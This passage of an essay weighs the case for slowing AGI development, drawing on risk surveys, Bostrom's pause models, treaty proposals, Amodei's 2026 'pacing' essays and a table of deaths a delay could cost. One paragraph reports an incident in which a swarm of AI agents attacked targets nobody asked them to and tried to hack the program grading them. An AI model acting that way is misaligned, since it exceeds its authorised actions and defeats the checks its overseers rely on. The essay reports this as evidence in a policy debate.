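The formula can include such outcomes once we give them a value. If a good long life counts as 1, death as 0 and permanent servitude as −1, then a 5% chance of extinction together with a 5% chance of servitude is as bad as a 15% chance of extinction alone. The −1 is arbitrary, and people will disagree about it, but leaving servitude out amounts to treating it as no loss.

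Including the misuse of AI in the risk of catastrophe makes the danger larger, but doesn't show that delay reduces it. More research on control would not stop a dictator from using a well-controlled AI, and might help the dictator do so. To reduce this part of the risk, the time gained by delay would have to be used for laws and treaties.

### Where the 5% comes from

The 5% comes from an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In one question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered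 it.

Bengio cites the median risk estimate, 5%, but the mean, 16.2%, is the better figure for someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right. The difference is large enough to change whether a year's delay is worthwhile. Suppose research lowers the risk by a tenth each year. If the risk starts at 5%, waiting a year lowers it by 0.5 percentage points, less than the 0.7 needed to justify the delay. If it starts at 16.2%, the reduction is 1.6 points, and only 0.6 is needed. The longest wait that could be worthwhile also rises, to about twenty years.

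Neither figure is quite what the formula requires, because the question set no date and did not ask what would happen if companies launched AGI now. Respondents may therefore have already allowed for future safety work. Grace and colleagues also warn that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting. When they asked about full automation in two similar ways, the dates for a 50% chance were 2047 and 2116.

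Newer evidence does little to replace the survey. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the results of the next round as forthcoming. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in late 2025, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. But a catastrophe there could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far from extinction. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models the 2023 question and warns that their answers probably reflect their training data, including earlier polls of experts.

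Bengio uses the 5% figure to answer people who compare concern about AI with Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that we should bet on God's existence because the possible loss is infinite, so even a minute probability is enough. Bengio replies that 5% is not minute and that losses need not be infinite to be unacceptable, so this is an ordinary decision under risk. The reply works well for calculations that count only living people, where at most 8.3 billion lives are at stake, but less well for Bostrom's argument about a millionth of a percentage point, which depends almost entirely on a vast future.

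Some people dismiss the danger because nobody can calculate it reliably, and Bengio concedes that there are no quantitative models of it like those for the climate. He trusts the 5% estimate "to some extent", much as he trusts economists' long-term predictions, and thinks it should inform policy alongside reasoned arguments. This is a fair answer to someone who wants to ignore the risk. But an accelerationist who accepts the 5% can still ask how much a year's delay would lower it, and the researchers surveyed were not asked this.

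## Checking whether a slowdown would leave the benefits within reach

Unlike extinction, a slowdown can be reversed. Governments can end it when they choose, and a cure for cancer can still be found afterward. But people who die in the meantime will never receive the delayed benefits.

### What irreversibility adds

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that irreversibility can be an extra reason to wait. Suppose a company wants to flood a valley for a dam, but people may learn in the next few years that the valley is worth more as it is. The company can still build the dam later if it waits, but it can't get the valley back after flooding it. Economists call the extra value of waiting option value. It exists only if people learn something in the meantime and can act on it.

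Suppose a new AGI is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to have a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that 0.75% of people die in each year of waiting whom a safe AGI would have saved. If its developers launch at once, the average person has a 95% chance of surviving. If they wait a year and learn nothing, this falls to 94.3%. Now suppose a year of tests would show which kind of AGI it is, and five more years of work would reduce the dangerous kind's risk to 1%. Launching a safe AGI after one year and a dangerous one after six gives a 96.9% chance of surviving. Waiting six years whatever the tests show gives 95.0%, no better than launching at once, so the whole gain comes from choosing the launch date after seeing the results.

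OpenAI and Anthropic supported an open letter on "pacing" AI that calls for an option of this kind. According to Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement*, the letter's implicit argument is that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously dangerous, and that the world should build the means to slow it down.

A delay can also destroy option value if it never ends. Bostrom compares launching AGI to getting into cold water, where a swimmer who fully intends to go in keeps deciding to wait another minute. He adds that the people in charge might always be fairly young and healthy, and so always prefer to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent an endless delay, but that it becomes more of a worry if a single international body controls the timing.

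### When people learn the most

Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have an AGI they could deploy, and Phase 2 is any further wait before they deploy it. Safety researchers in Phase 1 have only weaker systems to study and don't know how AGI will be designed, while in Phase 2 they can examine the real system and use it to help with their work. Bostrom assumes that in Phase 2 the risk falls very fast for some weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, about as fast as in Phase 1 for several years, and very slowly after that.

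In most of his scenarios, developers should therefore pause for a few months to a few years once they have AGI. His motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because in many scenarios developers should also get through Phase 1 faster than they otherwise would.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says he thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a similar objection to slowing down, that safety work is probably better when people do it just before they build the risky AI. If this is right, much of the safety research in a slowdown that began when Bengio wrote his essay would have come too early. But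 Bengio also wanted time for laws and treaties, and if these take years to set up, governments can't leave them until Phase 2.

Bostrom's model also depends on someone being able to stop at the right moment. Bengio argues that an AI as good as the top AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies and might turn AGI into superintelligence within months. AGI would then be changing fastest just when it was most useful to study. Bostrom also puts all the risk of catastrophe at the launch, as if studying the system beforehand were safe. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, but he thinks a more capable swarm with similar aims could have done catastrophic damage.

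Bostrom also models safety tests for an AGI whose risk is unknown. The AGI fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk. The best policy is to launch when the results look good and keep working when they don't. Such tests are good at catching very dangerous systems, but Bostrom says they usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They would be even less useful for enforcing Bengio's personal limit of 1%. A system with a constant 5% risk would pass ten tests in a row 60% of the time, compared with 90% for a system with a 1% risk.

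### How a pause can fail

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, development could continue in secret or in less cooperative countries. If the pause exempts national security, the work may move to the military, where the public sees less of it.

Another concern is that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so AI would leap ahead when the pause ended, and people would have had no chance to get used to the stages in between. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, agrees that stopping and then resuming in a worse position looks like a blunder. He is more sympathetic to pacing, which means choosing how fast AI advances and slowing down when institutions can't keep up, but he complains that nobody has worked out what it would involve.

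Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose auditing how AI companies use their computing power and limiting the share that goes to capabilities research. In their illustration, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Such a slowdown could give people more of the AI that already exists, which an accelerationist should welcome. But companies could switch the chips back to research when the limit ended, so the stockpile would remain and governments would have to raise the limit gradually.

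Bostrom also fears that enforcing a pause would require a powerful control apparatus, which could push the world towards totalitarianism. That risk is hard to avoid entirely, because weak enforcement rewards those who cheat, and strict global enforcement leaves nowhere for development to continue if the pause lasts longer than needed. He suggests a more limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

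A pause also prolongs the world's exposure to other dangers that more advanced AI might help prevent, including the misuse of existing AI. But medicine could improve during a pause, so that fewer people die while waiting. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, even without AGI, age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. A 50-year wait would then lead to no more deaths than a wait of less than ten years would now. But he doesn't expect AI that falls just short of AGI to lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials.

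The leading company could avoid most of these problems by pausing only until a rival catches up, which requires no regulator. But Bostrom puts the current lead at a few months, and in his own models the best pause is often longer than that.

### China and treaties

Many people in the West oppose slowing down because they fear that China would pull ahead. Bengio takes this fear seriously because he thinks AGI could help autocrats stay in power and even establish a world government, and he calls the competition a "tragic dilemma". But China also speeds up because it fears the United States, and a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten both countries. He therefore hopes both will invest in safety and perhaps share research that makes AI safer without making it more capable. He worries that leaders will find an enemy's victory easier to imagine than a loss of control, because countries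 have centuries of experience with war.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. How much precaution it can take depends on the size of its lead. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A lead of that size could allow a delay of some months, but a ten-year delay would need China's agreement.

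Bengio thinks a treaty needs a common interest and a way to check that everyone complies. Governments share an interest in avoiding extinction, if they understand the danger. Checking compliance is harder because software is easy to change and hide. He suggests advanced chips that nobody could hide and that would run only code approved by an authority both sides had chosen. Very few companies supply such chips, which gives governments some control over them. But the method would fail if someone found a way to train AGI with far less computing power, or stole a finished model, which can run without these chips. Bengio concedes this and wants several layers of protection.

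Bengio also says a treaty must share AI's benefits worldwide, since poorer countries would otherwise have little reason to sign. Sharing them could bring treatments to some people sooner than a race between rich countries would, even if AGI arrived later.

Elsewhere in the essay, Bengio says the world has enough resources for both safety and capabilities research if the efforts start now. An accelerationist might then ask why anyone should slow down. Bengio answers that people must work out how to make AGI safe before they build it, and in 2024 he thought they were investing too little in this. More money helps, but some research can't be hurried much, so his answer supports spending more now and slowing down if safety still lags behind capabilities.

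### Whether faster growth is safer

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more ambitious argument for speed in a 2020 paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*. As Bostrom summarises it, humanity may be in a "time of perils", in which it can build doomsday technologies but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing disaster. As in Jones's model, richer people put more weight on survival, so they spend more on safety. Faster growth could therefore shorten the dangerous period and make long-term survival more likely, even if it raises near-term risk. A later version, written with the economist Philip Trammell, adds that faster progress leaves less time at each dangerous level of technology.

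If the period lasts 40 years and the risk of extinction is 0.5% each year, the total risk is 18%. If doubling the growth rate halves the period but raises the yearly risk to 0.7%, the total falls to 13%.

This is a good argument about dangers that build up over time, such as the yearly chance of a nuclear war. It is weaker for a danger that comes from a single step, such as launching a superintelligence, because taking the step sooner doesn't make it safer, and people have to do the safety work first. The argument also supports economic growth in general, since growth makes people willing to pay for safety. Speeding up AI capabilities in particular could bring the danger before people are rich enough, or have had time, to deal with it.

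### The dispute over pacing

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei accepts nearly everything accelerationists say about the benefits. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But he asks companies to slow AI's improvement, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack by OpenAI's agents. He thinks an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He wants outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, and finally an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

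OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him, but Donald Trump did not, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Trump said "Whoever wins AI, wins," called the companies' concerns "a hoax", and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. His former AI adviser David Sacks suspected that the companies wanted rules to protect them from newer rivals. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that the call may be sincere but points out that a slowdown would also suit the leading companies. We can't judge from the companies' motives how much safer an extra year would make AI.

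In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz notices that opponents of the pacing letter want AI to go fast but mean something fairly modest by "fast". Some of the dispute may therefore be about forecasts. Someone who expects AI to improve steadily over decades sees little need to slow it down, but might want to if they expected the same progress in two years.

There is also an accelerationist argument for slowing down, which *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) summarizes as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". One way a slowdown could speed up progress overall is by preventing an accident. If racing ahead carries a 20% chance of a disaster that leads to a 15-year ban, the expected delay is three years, so a one-year slowdown that prevented the disaster would bring the benefits sooner on average. Nuclear power, which Andreessen uses as a warning against caution,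 suffered badly from public fear after accidents.

Sacks also told the companies to slow down if they were worried and to "stop pretending you need anyone else’s permission". Anthropic slowed down in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic would have been working on other stages of training then anyway.

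Even if Anthropic's six-week delay is entirely genuine, it may achieve little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, based on a model by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

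Lifland's group wants a far greater slowdown. In July, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* describes the proposal as a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries keep improving AI slowly and openly. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate with China. If negotiations failed, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

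### What each delay could cost

The table multiplies 170,000 deaths a day by each of Lifland's estimates of the delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work, a capability close to AGI in Bengio's sense.

| Slowdown | Estimated delay | Most deaths it could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic puts off pretraining by six weeks | 2–3 days | 340,000–510,000 |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 4 weeks | 4.8 million |
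| A law makes companies wait 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months | 18–26 million |
| Capabilities research gets at most 15% of computing power | About a year | 62 million |
| Amodei's "extra year or two" | 1–2 years | 62–124 million |
| Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 | 10 years | 620 million |

Like the earlier figure of 62 million deaths a year, these are upper bounds, because they assume that AGI would end all death as soon as it arrived. The true death toll of the 2040 plan is especially likely to be lower, since AI would keep improving throughout the decade and could produce many cures before anyone built a superintelligence. The number of deaths per day may rise as the world's population ages, but this effect is much smaller.

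At the upper bound, Anthropic's delay would lead to half a million deaths, about 0.006% of the world's population, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of everyone dying by 0.006 percentage points. At the upper bound for the 2040 plan, about as many people would die as in the ten-year pause in Barnett's example, a larger share of the population than the 5% risk that Bengio cites. With a quarter as many deaths, the plan could be worthwhile if it removed enough of the risk. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the plan, puts the danger much higher than 5%, and its *AI 2040* cites its earlier prediction that the race would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

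### What the summits agreed

Bengio says the summits in Britain in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 endorsed his path, and they did agree on the general aim. At the British summit, held at Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that AI offers enormous opportunities and that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. They promised to study the risks together and develop policies to deal with them. But the declaration was not binding and did not commit anyone to a treaty or a slowdown. The G7's Hiroshima principles, which Bengio also cites, were voluntary guidance for developers.

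The closest thing to a promise to slow down came from sixteen companies, which agreed in Seoul to set limits on severe risks and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they couldn't keep below those limits. The companies would choose the limits themselves, and no government promised to enforce them.

The consensus on safety had weakened by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The summit's main declaration was mostly about making AI accessible and sustainable, with little about catastrophe. The United States and Britain declined to sign it. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the meeting he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

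Governments have since moved partly back towards Bengio's position. According to Amodei, the White House has agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and its Accord on Super Intelligence recommends putting independent evaluators inside AI companies.
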